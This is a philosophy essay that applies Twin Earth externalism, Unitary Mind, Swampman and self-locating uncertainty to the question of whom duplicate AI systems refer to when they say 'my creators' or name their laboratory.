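Farkas limits her argument to general concepts, so it doesn't apply to a name like "Larkfield", but it may apply to A1's goal. Every engineer who has dealt with A1 lives on A1's side of the universe, yet A1's concept of an engineer surely covers the engineers in B2. If A1's goal works like a general concept, the same reasoning suggests that it is about anyone like B1. But if part of the goal works like a name, her argument doesn't rule out that it is about B1 alone.

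### What people say when researchers ask them

Putnam and Kripke both relied on judgements about imagined cases. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) asked students to judge a case adapted from Kripke, in which Kurt Gödel stole the proof of his famous theorem from an unknown man called Schmidt. A character called John has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. The students were asked whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the man who really proved the theorem or the man who stole the proof. He is talking about the thief if the name refers through its history, and about Schmidt if it refers to whoever fits John's description.

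The participants were about 70 undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and the University of Hong Kong. On two stories of this type, the Western students chose the thief about 57% of the time and the Chinese students about 32%. The groups did not differ significantly on two other stories based on Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah. The variation within each group is as much a problem for Kripke's view as the difference between the groups, since the Western students were nearly evenly divided.

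Later results were mixed. Barry Lam (2010) gave new stories to Cantonese speakers in Cantonese and found no comparable difference from English speakers. Machery and several colleagues then gave the Gödel story to Chinese participants in Chinese and found the original pattern again. The question is also ambiguous, because "talking about" can mean whom the name refers to or whom John has in mind.

These studies concern names for individuals, so they are a reason to be less confident that the history of "Larkfield" alone determines what it refers to. But they are no reason to think that A1 might mean B2's laboratory instead. In the Gödel story, the description picks out one man and the history another, whereas a general description of B1's laboratory fits both laboratories. Someone who prefers descriptions would therefore have to say that A1's word refers to both or to neither, or add something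 like "the one here". The studies don't bear on "my creators", which depends on the rule for "my" and not on a name. A survey could test both expressions directly by describing the two matching laboratories and asking whom A1 means by each.

Other experiments have tested Twin Earth itself. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) found in four experiments that people tend to think the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense and not in another. In *Reports from Twin Earth*, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2021) found that both appearance and underlying nature affect whether people apply a kind term, and that their judgements come in degrees. Both results count against Putnam's assumption that XYZ simply isn't water. However, they concern only words for kinds. The two laboratories contain the same kinds of things, and B2's resemblance to B1 does not make it partly true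 that B2 built A1.

### One mind in two bodies

All these objections leave two speakers in the story, but according to a thesis that Tappenden calls Unitary Mind, a single observer's mind can exist in many matching brains at once. In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, Tappenden (2019) compares a mind and its brains to a sentence and its written copies. Two copies of a sentence are still one sentence, and on his view two matching brains have one mind. In *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, Tappenden (2017) quotes a much older discussion of the idea, a dialogue by the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz. A character in it considers whether matching people on two very distant spheres are the same person, and dismisses this as a "manifest absurdity".

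Tappenden changes Twin Earth so that Oscar and his twin are one man, Scar, who has two bodies. When Scar looks at his glass, the liquid he sees is a set with two members, the H2O in one glass and the XYZ in the other. The liquid is clear and quenches thirst because both members have those properties, but it has no definite chemical composition because the members differ in composition. Scar has one thought about one thing, so Putnam no longer has an example of matching brains with thoughts that differ in content.

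Scar then analyses the liquid. His two bodies move in step until the instruments give different readings, then one says "H2O" and the other says "XYZ". According to Tappenden, Scar has split into two observers, Oscar and Toscar. They can't both be identical to Scar, because then they would be identical to each other. Tappenden instead uses Ted Sider's stage theory, on which a person at any moment is one stage in a longer history, so Scar *will be* Oscar and *will be* Toscar, and each of them *was* Scar.

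Tappenden suggests that complex computers might have minds in the same way that brains do. If A1 and A2 have minds, then on his view they are one AI, A, until their inputs differ. Each engineer is likewise one person, whose body is the set of matching bodies in the two laboratories, and A's creators are a single team.

In the earlier case of the fire in B2's building, B2's engineers see the fire and B1's don't, so the team splits at once. For a moment, nothing about the fire has reached either machine.

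| | If there are two AIs | If there is one AI until the inputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| "My creators", before the fire | A1 means B1 and A2 means B2 | A means the set of both |
| "My creators are in danger", before the fire affects any input | False for A1 and true for A2 | Neither definitely true nor definitely false |
| "My creators", after A2's camera shows the fire | A1 means B1 and A2 means B2 | A has split, so A1 means B1 and A2 means B2 |

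The middle row matters for Yli-Vakkuri's argument from truth, which compares two beliefs and so doesn't apply if there is only one. Unitary Mind also goes further than ecumenical internalism, because it implies that even the reference is the same.

This view has an odd consequence for memory. Suppose that after the fire A1 finds an old log containing the sentence "I thank my creators." A1 might take this to be about B1 alone, but when A wrote the sentence, "my creators" referred to both teams. Tappenden accepts a similar result for water. He argues that if Twin Earth is possible, it is possible that the Thames in the painter William Hogarth's time contained something with no definite chemical composition, although people today call the river's contents H2O.

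A physical difference doesn't split an observer until it changes what the observer registers. Tappenden (2023), in *Set Theory and Many Worlds*, describes someone on Earth who watches the roll of a quantum die on Mars through a telescope. A quantum die gives a random result that depends on a quantum measurement. During the several minutes the light takes to reach Earth, the die shows no definite number relative to this observer, though it does relative to anyone on Mars. The observer splits only when their brains have processed different images. Similarly, the fire would not split A until something about it changed what one of the machines registered.

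With only two laboratories, a single difference is enough to give each AI its own builders. It would not be enough in an infinite universe like the one Tegmark describes, because any finite series of inputs would recur in infinitely many laboratories. Each AI that resulted from a split would still run on infinitely many machines, so "my creators" would never refer to B1 alone, however much A1 learned.

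### Sets that weigh something

Philosophers usually think of sets as abstract, so you couldn't boil water in a set of two kettles. Yet A's laboratory has to contain a kettle that weighs as much as one kettle, and the two kettles together weigh twice that. Tappenden therefore adopts a second hypothesis, Concrete Sets, on which a set of physical individuals is itself a physical object, with all and only the properties that its members share. He makes exceptions for properties that logic excludes, such as the number of members.

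Tappenden illustrates this with a pair of gloves. The left and right gloves are put in matching boxes, and the boxes are placed in matching rooms, each containing a duplicate of the same woman. On his view there is only one woman, Diana, and she has one box. If she weighs it, she finds the weight of one glove. That glove is made for one hand, but it is neither a left glove nor a right glove. When she opens the box, she splits into someone who finds a left glove and someone who finds a right one.

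To make sense of this, Tappenden borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's suggestion that we can treat an individual as identical to the set that contains only that individual. He acknowledges that this violates the axiom of foundation, a standard principle of set theory that prevents a set from being a member of itself. He knows of no argument that Quine's suggestion is unintelligible, but a claim about what kettles are needs more support than that. His two hypotheses cannot support each other, because he says that each needs the other to be intelligible. At best, the story of Scar shows that Putnam's way of counting thinkers is optional, without giving us a reason to adopt Tappenden's.

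### Bostrom's case for two minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already rejected a similar view. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), he asks whether two brains in the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he leaves aside how many persons there are. He gives three arguments for Duplication.

One objection is that, if Unification is true, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so there seems to be no moral reason not to do it. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state would exist somewhere whatever we did, so Unification would also imply that we could never add any pain or pleasure.

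Another argument is about evidence. Suppose the universe is so large that people have every possible experience. Then somebody gets a reading of 3.1 kelvin for the temperature of the background radiation left over from the early universe, even if the true figure is 2.7. Bostrom thinks our own readings are still evidence because accurate readings are far more common than misleading ones. But if Unification is true, each exact type of experience occurs only once, so accurate readings would not be more common.

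He also finds Unification odd in itself. On this view, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later. Whether you felt anything would depend on brains in distant galaxies that have no causal connection with yours.

Tappenden answers only the objection about distant brains. He says it overlooks that, on his view, the observer's surroundings are also sets with members in all the matching regions. The members don't need to affect one another, any more than two copies of a novel do. This reply is reasonable, since on his view no brain switches another's experience on or off. His theory can also deal with the argument from evidence, because on that theory an observation's probability depends on its share of the whole set, and misleading readings would have a tiny share. The argument about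 pain is harder to answer. He could say that a copy increases the share of painful experience, but it is unclear why a larger share would be worse if there is still only one pain.

Bostrom then uses a computer to ask when one mind becomes two. He describes a computer running a program that has conscious experience. Someone divides every wire and component lengthwise with a sheet of insulation, then moves the two halves far apart. Bostrom argues that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because from then on the halves would compute different things if they received different inputs, even if their inputs never actually differ.

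By this test, A1 and A2 are two minds, because if someone in B1 typed a different question, only A1's answer would change. Bostrom counts minds by what the systems would do separately, while Tappenden counts them by whether anything they register actually differs. Bostrom's method better fits how we count machines. B1 could switch A1 off and leave A2 running, which would be strange if they were a single AI.

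Bostrom was also answering Zuboff (1990), who had earlier defended the view that there is one mind. In *One Self*, Zuboff imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that you were in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one for each body, and that it makes no difference whether we say the bodies changed places or only exchanged their matter.

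### Branching in Everett's theory

Tappenden is mainly interested in Everett's branching version of quantum mechanics. Everett compared an observer to an intelligent amoeba that repeatedly divides, with each new amoeba keeping its parent's memories. Scar splits in the same way, and Tappenden thinks the resemblance is not a coincidence. He proposes that an electron with no definite position is a set of electrons in different positions. Similarly, he takes Schrödinger's cat, which quantum mechanics seems to describe as both alive and dead while its box is closed, to be the set of a live cat and a dead one.

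He also uses the idea to explain how probability can make sense if every outcome occurs. Suppose an observer rolls a quantum die with six equally likely results, and the observer's body is an infinite set of matching bodies. The set divides into six parts, each one sixth of the whole. The observer can be certain beforehand that every number will come up and still assign a probability of 1/6 to seeing a four.

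*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) reports an objection by Jeffrey Barrett. If both observers after a two-way split are my future selves, each result should have a probability of one, and if neither is, each should have a probability of zero. The paper replies that one person can have several future selves, as in Tappenden's account. This answers the claim that the present observer has no future, but it doesn't by itself explain why a result that I will certainly see, as one of my future selves, should have a probability below one. Tappenden has to add that the probability of seeing a result can differ from the probability that it occurs.

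A physicist can accept Everett's branches without accepting Unitary Mind. According to *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), the philosopher David Wallace argues that branching leads to the view that several persons share one physical state. This is nearly the reverse of Tappenden's view that one person has several bodies. If Wallace is right, a machine about to branch already hosts more than one AI, all built by the same team. The two machines in B1's and B2's laboratories would still host different AIs with different builders.

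## Copied, moved and accidental AIs, and what each can know

So far, A1 and A2 have had matching histories in different places. Externalists also have to cover machines that got A1's weights another way, and some of their verdicts are strange. None of these machines could tell which case it was in by examining itself, so we also have to ask what each could know about whom it refers to.

### Copies of A1

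Suppose B1 copies A1's weights onto a second computer to make a new system, C. C is exactly like A1, and therefore exactly like A2, but it has its weights because of A1's training. So "Larkfield" in C's output refers to B1's laboratory, wherever C runs. A2 is just as similar to A1, but its "Larkfield" refers to a different laboratory because nobody copied A2 from A1.

Cappelen and Dever describe a network that learns from duck photographs on a computer in Oslo. Someone then emails the program to a computer in Austin. They leave open whether the program in Austin is also about ducks, but emailing it seems unlikely to change what it is about. A letter photocopied in another city still refers to the people its writer had in mind.

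It is less clear who counts as the creator of a copy. The technician who typed the copy command brought C into existence, but printing a novel doesn't make someone its author. If "my creators" means the people who made the system what it is, C means B1. If it means whoever set up this installation, C means the technician, who might work for somebody else.

Suppose a courier brings A1's file to B2's laboratory, and a technician overwrites A2's identical file with it. No bits change, but the weights on that machine now result from B1's training instead of B2's. An externalist therefore seems committed to saying that "Larkfield" on that machine now names B1's laboratory instead of B2's. Some readers will think this odd consequence refutes externalism. An externalist can reply that replacing a painting with a perfect forgery also changes whose work is on the wall.

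### A1 at the other laboratory

Suppose the courier switches A1 off, carries it to B2's site and puts it in A2's place overnight. In the morning, A1 answers questions from B2's staff as usual. If the heating has failed only in B2's building and A1 reports that Larkfield is cold, its report is presumably false, because its word "Larkfield" still refers to B1's laboratory.

Philosophers call the human version of this "slow switching". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes how secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. At first his word "water" still refers to H2O. But he keeps using it around XYZ and in conversation with people who mean XYZ, and over time it comes to refer to XYZ, though he never notices the move or the change in reference.

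A1's expressions would not all be affected in the same way:

| Expression | A1's first day at B2's site | After years there |
|---|---|---|
| "the people typing to me" | B2 | B2 |
| "Larkfield" | B1's laboratory | Perhaps B2's laboratory |
| "my creators" | B1 | B1, unless B2 has largely rebuilt A1 |

Moving A1 does not change the referent of "my creators", because B1 built A1 however long it stays. The referent of the name is harder to determine, because it may depend on what has happened since A1 learned the name.

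The British philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1973 that a name can come to refer to something else without anyone intending it. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood the name, and it became attached to the island. As Cohen reports, Evans concluded that "the causal theory unamended is not adequate". If a name always referred to what it first named, "Madagascar" would still refer to part of the mainland. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) traces the real history and dates the decisive shift to the 16th century.

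Evans's amendment was that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. Cappelen and Dever adapt this dominant-source principle for AIs. In one of Evans's examples, a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles there, and the older villagers take him for the youth and call him "Turnip". At first most of what they associate with the name comes from the youth. As they get to know the stranger, information from him becomes more important, and eventually the name refers to him. Evans thought dominance depends on how much each piece of information matters, as well as on how many pieces there are. Michaelson (2022) defends another solution, a version of the causal theory that is meant to accommodate such shifts.

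A1's move resembles the story of Turnip, except that the stranger differs from the youth, while B2's laboratory is just like B1's. Training changes a model's weights very little when the model already predicts the text well, so even if B2 retrained A1 on all of its own archive, nearly everything A1 had stored about Larkfield would still come from B1's laboratory. On Evans's account, the name's reference would begin to shift only once the laboratories differed, for example when B2 appointed a new director and A1 learned her name.

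A name could also have two equal sources. Developers sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights. Because A1 and A2 have identical weights, averaging them would produce the same weights again, but the result would depend equally on both laboratories. "Larkfield" would then have no dominant source in the merged system, so it might refer to neither laboratory, even though the system would be indistinguishable from A1.

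### When the weights stay fixed or a new owner changes them

If B2 never retrains A1, the information in A1's weights can't change. Cappelen and Dever think the referent could shift anyway, because which source of information counts as dominant depends partly on what the system's interpreters care about. They imagine a system that assesses the economic outlook from data about the whole United States but comes to rely mainly on data from California. They would decide which economy its outputs are about by choosing the interpretation that gives its users the most knowledge.

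They adapt this principle from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who prefers counting knowledge to counting true beliefs. In his example, Alex thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and judges that she has three traits, none of which she has. By chance, a stranger in New Zealand has all three. If we tried to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, we would have to say that his word "she" refers to the stranger. But Alex knows nothing about the stranger, whereas he does know that Bea is in front of him.

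This distinction helps with A1. Almost everything it has stored about Larkfield is true of both laboratories, so counting truths wouldn't favour either. But A1's information came from B1's laboratory, so its sentence "Larkfield's basement floods" can pass on knowledge of that basement. Someone in B2 who applies the sentence to the basement downstairs gets a true belief only because the buildings happen to match. But once B2 connects A1 to its own meters and cameras, most of what the staff learn from A1 is about their own laboratory. The principle might then favour B2's laboratory, even though A1's weights are unchanged. If so, A1's readers help determine what its words refer to, which goes beyond the claim that its history does.

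A new owner might also change A1 deliberately. Cappelen and Dever describe a network that recognises Pacific black ducks. Someone adjusts its weights using a description of an eider's colouring, without training it on photographs of eiders, and it then identifies eiders fairly reliably. They also describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might become better than its developers at detecting cancer, discover a medically sounder category, or drift toward features of no medical interest. They find it plausible that many questions about what such systems represent have no answer until people decide how to interpret the systems.

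The same uncertainty would apply to A1 if Brightwell bought it and rewarded it for pleasing Brightwell's staff. A1's goal might come to be about Brightwell's staff, or it might still be about B1, but A1 would serve B1 badly. "My creators" might come to include both teams, much as a house can have two architects if the second rebuilds most of it.

### A machine that nobody built

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning reduces him to ashes in a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, behaves just as Davidson did and seems to other people to have thoughts, but Davidson held that it has none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he didn't explain why we should accept this, but he held that in the most basic cases the meaning of a person's words depends on what has caused the person to apply them, a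 causal history that Swampman lacks.

Suppose lightning strikes a scrapyard and produces a working computer, S, with A1's program and weights. Nobody built S, so its phrase "my creators" refers to nobody. An internalist can agree, because the rule that maps a system to its builders picks out nobody for S. Someone who follows Davidson would go further and deny that S's words mean anything, so S's sentence "My creators are kind" would be as meaningless as the ants' sentence about Peano.

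Many people find this absurd. If engineers put S in A1's place and ask it about the cooling pump, it recommends a new seal, in the same words A1 used yesterday. They fit one, and the pump works. It is hard to believe that A1's advice was about the pump and S's was about nothing.

A follower of Davidson can explain the successful repair without attributing any thoughts to S, because the engineers read its output as English and supply the meaning themselves. Others reply that some content depends on how a thinker's states are connected to one another, and S's states are connected in the same way as A1's. For example, if someone believes that something exists, it is hard to imagine a duplicate of them who doesn't believe it too. If S's word "creators" gets its meaning in a similar way, "My creators are kind" means something but doesn't refer to anyone.

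As Landau and Keren explain, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks it can acquire some by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. After S has spent some months in B1's laboratory, its word "Larkfield" might refer to that laboratory, although "my creators" would still refer to nobody. This softens Davidson's verdict but doesn't remove it, since S's advice is as useful on its first day as it is later. And unlike a human, S may never learn in the way Shea's reply requires if nobody updates its weights.

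### Knowing what one is thinking

A1, C and S would all produce the sentence "'My creators' refers to my creators." If they have thoughts at all, A1 and C can know that this is true without investigating anything, because it follows from how quotation and reference work. S would need to add "if it refers to anyone". A2 can know the corresponding truth about its own phrase. But neither A1 nor A2 can work out by reflection alone whether its creators are B1 or B2.

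The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued that this kind of ignorance is a serious problem for externalists. We ordinarily assume that people can know what they are thinking without doing research. But after a slow switch, Oscar can't tell by reflection whether he is thinking about H2O or XYZ. So if externalism is true, he doesn't seem to know what he is thinking.

Burge replied that some judgements make themselves true. Oscar can't judge "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet" without thinking that water is wet. If a switch changes the content of that thought, it changes the content of the judgement in the same way, so it can't make the judgement false. A1 could likewise judge "I am thinking, with this very thought, that my creators are in danger." The judgement would be true, and "my creators" would refer to B1.

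This protects only a small class of judgements about what one is thinking at that moment. It also doesn't give Oscar what Falvey and Owens call comparative knowledge, the ability to tell a thought from its Twin Earth counterpart. Externalists commonly concede that reflection can't provide this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge adds that Oscar doesn't need to know the conditions that make his thought possible, such as having lived around H2O. Max de Gaynesford objects that in switching cases we can't assume those conditions hold.

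Other externalists say we can ignore switches unless they are a realistic possibility. Someone driving past a barn can know it is a barn without ruling out that it is only a painted front, provided there are no painted fronts nearby. Peter Ludlow replied that people do undergo switches less dramatic than being moved to Twin Earth. British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" for opposite vegetables, so someone who moves between the two countries may start to mean something different by the words without noticing. Ludlow's objection is stronger for AIs, because engineers routinely copy models and move them between machines, and the model may not receive any record of it.

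### Remembering after a switch

Boghossian also argued from memory. Let t1 be a time before the switch and t2 a time long after it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the argument runs:

1. If Oscar forgets nothing, he knows at t2 whatever he knew at t1.
2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. At t2 he doesn't know that he had the thought about water.
4. So he didn't know it at t1 either.

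One reply to step 1 is that people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. If the driver enters a region full of painted barn fronts, she may no longer know that she is looking at a barn, although her memory is fine. Ludlow suggested that the contents of memory shift to suit the new surroundings. If Oscar once believed that people can drown in water, he will now remember that people can drown in XYZ, which is useful to know on Twin Earth. Critics answer that Oscar has then forgotten something about water. Burge thought instead that memory preserves the earlier thought, which would make step 3 false.

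An AI might have both kinds of memory. Suppose A1 wrote "Larkfield is cold" in a log before its move, and B2 later retrained it until "Larkfield" referred to B2's laboratory. The sentence in the log would still be about B1's laboratory, as on Burge's view. But if A1 answered from its weights, it would use "Larkfield" to mean B2's laboratory even when describing the past, as on Ludlow's view. If A1 then read its own log, it might take the sentence to be about B2's laboratory.

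Telling A1 about the move might not help. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes a thinker who learns that someone has switched him several times but not when, so he can't tell whether last year's thoughts were about water or its counterpart. A1 would be in the same position unless the log recorded dates and locations. Engineers with the transport records could settle the question, but A1 couldn't settle it by reflection.

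According to the review of *Content and Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Boghossian thought we couldn't accept the conclusion that we are ignorant of our own minds, but he still sees no satisfactory explanation of how we know them if externalism is true.

### Learning too much by reflection

Michael McKinsey raised the opposite worry, that externalism would let people know too much. Applied to A1, his argument goes:

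1. If I am thinking that Larkfield is cold, then Larkfield exists or once existed.
2. I am thinking that Larkfield is cold.
3. So Larkfield exists or once existed.

A1 could supposedly know step 1 by reasoning about externalism and step 2 by reflecting on its own thoughts. It could then prove that a certain laboratory exists without consulting any evidence about the world, which seems absurd.

Externalists can respond in several ways, such as denying that philosophy alone establishes step 1. Burge thought that somebody with no water around could acquire the concept of water by forming a theory about H2O, so having the concept doesn't guarantee that there is water nearby. A name can also fail to refer, as "Atlantis" presumably does. A writer who invented a laboratory called "Larkfield" might have thoughts very like A1's, so A1 would need historical evidence to establish that the name it uses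 began with a real place.

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright allow that the argument might be valid but deny that it could give anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion. On their view, A1 is entitled to rely on step 2 only if it already takes for granted that its name isn't empty. Using the argument would then be like checking whether a newspaper is reliable by reading its own articles about itself. Critics reply that if A1 may take the conclusion for granted without evidence, the absurdity remains.

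Others accept that knowing one's own thoughts depends on experience of the world. On this view, A1 couldn't know step 2 by reflection alone. Sarah Sawyer and Bill Brewer accept that reflection can support conclusions about our surroundings, but Sawyer thinks the support is too weak to refute a sceptic.

S, the machine made by chance, makes such reasoning look especially unreliable. S would produce the same three sentences even though nothing in its past connects it to any laboratory, so a reader can't tell from the reasoning alone whether they came from A1 or S.

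The argument doesn't work for "my creators". Someone who wrongly believes he has a brother can still use the phrase "my brother" meaningfully, and an AI can likewise think about "my creators" without having any. Even where the argument works, A1 couldn't use it to learn which laboratory is its own, because A2 would reason in the same words and reach a true conclusion about a different laboratory.

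### An AI in a simulation

Putnam himself used externalism to argue against a sceptical worry. In 1981 he imagined brains that have always floated in a vat, while a computer gives them experiences like ours. Nobody put them there, and their world contains no trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* lists three things that such a brain's word "tree" might refer to: the brain's own tree-like experiences, the electrical impulses that cause them, or the features of the computer program that cause the impulses. It favours the program features, because they affect the brain's use of "tree" much as trees affect ours. A simple version of Putnam's argument is:

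1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "tree" does not refer to trees.
2. My word "tree" refers to trees.
3. So I have not always been a brain in a vat.

Critics object that I can't know step 2 unless I already know that I'm not in a vat. One reply is that I know my word "tree" refers to trees if it refers to anything, because I understand quotation marks. That is enough for a revised version of the argument.

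A language model couldn't rely on this argument, because step 1 may be false in its case. Suppose A1 has always been in a simulation but learned English from text that people outside it wrote. If words can inherit reference from training text, A1's word "tree" refers to real trees, even though A1 has only dealt with simulated ones.

Whom "my creators" refers to depends on how A1 came to be in the simulation:

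- **Engineers outside built A1 and run it in a simulated office.** "My creators" refers to those engineers, even if A1 takes the simulated staff for its builders. If another company operates the simulation, the phrase still refers to the engineers and not to the operators.
- **A1 and its language both originated inside the simulation.** Simulated staff trained A1 on text by simulated writers. By Putnam's reasoning, A1's word for creating applies to what happens in the simulation, so "my creators" refers to the simulated staff. One could object that "creator" is a more general word than "tree" and also covers the programmers outside, who made the simulated staff and everything around them.
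- **B1 built A1 normally and moved it into a simulation last night.** "My creators" still refers to B1, and the simulated figures at the keyboard are not its creators.

The last case shows how little Putnam's argument rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a brain was only recently put in a vat, its words still refer to what they did before, so the argument can't show that I am not such a brain. A1 couldn't use the argument to show that B1 isn't testing it in a simulated copy of the laboratory, either.

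### Knowing who, but not where

Suppose A1 receives a map with one laboratory marked "north" and the other "south", and learns that each contains a machine exactly like itself. A1's phrase "my creators" refers to B1, in the north, but A1 still doesn't know whether its creators are the people in the north or those in the south. Like Lewis's two gods, A1 could know every general fact about the world and still not know its own place in it.

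Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where or when one is. In some cases a physical process determined the answer. If B1 tossed a fair coin to decide whether to move A1 overnight, A1 can give each location a probability of 1/2, because the coin was equally likely to land either way. In what Adlam calls pure self-locating uncertainty, all the candidates exist in the same world and no process selected which one the observer would be. Her example is a person who falls asleep and is replaced by seven duplicates, each with a different hair colour. Before looking in a mirror, each duplicate wonders which one she is. A1 and A2 are in this position, since nobody placed A1 in one of the two laboratories at random.

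A natural rule is to give every candidate the same probability. Adlam objects that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the northern laboratory runs one machine and the southern laboratory runs three, all with the same inputs. If we count machines, each machine should assign a probability of 1/4 to being in the north. If we count laboratories, that probability should be 1/2. With a die, we can study how it falls to choose between ways of counting, but here there is no such process.

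Adlam also argues that practical aims can't settle the matter, because in these cases the probabilities only express how much one cares about each duplicate. Suppose there is one machine in each laboratory, and both know that a fire is about to start in the north. Each can warn its own staff. A warning saves 10 units of harm where there is a fire and costs c units of disruption wherever it is given. The machines are duplicates, so either both warn or neither does:

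- If the aim is to help both teams equally, warning is worth 10 − 2c in total, so the machines should warn if c is below 5. A machine that gave the north a probability of 1/2 would do the same.
- If the aim is to help only the northern team, warning is worth 10 − c, so they should warn if c is below 10. They would then act as if each were certain of being in the north.

This supports Adlam's view for aims that identify the teams without referring to the machine itself. The view is less convincing if each machine wants to help its *own* creators. A1 then has a definite aim but still doesn't know whether a warning would help its creators, and the aim doesn't provide a probability that it would. Adlam could reply that A1 also has to decide how much to care about each place it might be in, but that seems to replace a question about where A1 is with one about what it wants.

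Simulations raise the same problem on a larger scale. If A1 learned that it was one of a thousand machines receiving identical inputs, 999 of them simulated and one ordinary, the equal-probability rule would make it 99.9% confident that it was simulated. Adlam thinks reason doesn't require this, so A1 could favour the hypothesis that it was the ordinary machine. Either way, "my creators" would refer to whoever built A1, but knowing this would not tell A1 which of the thousand machines it was.
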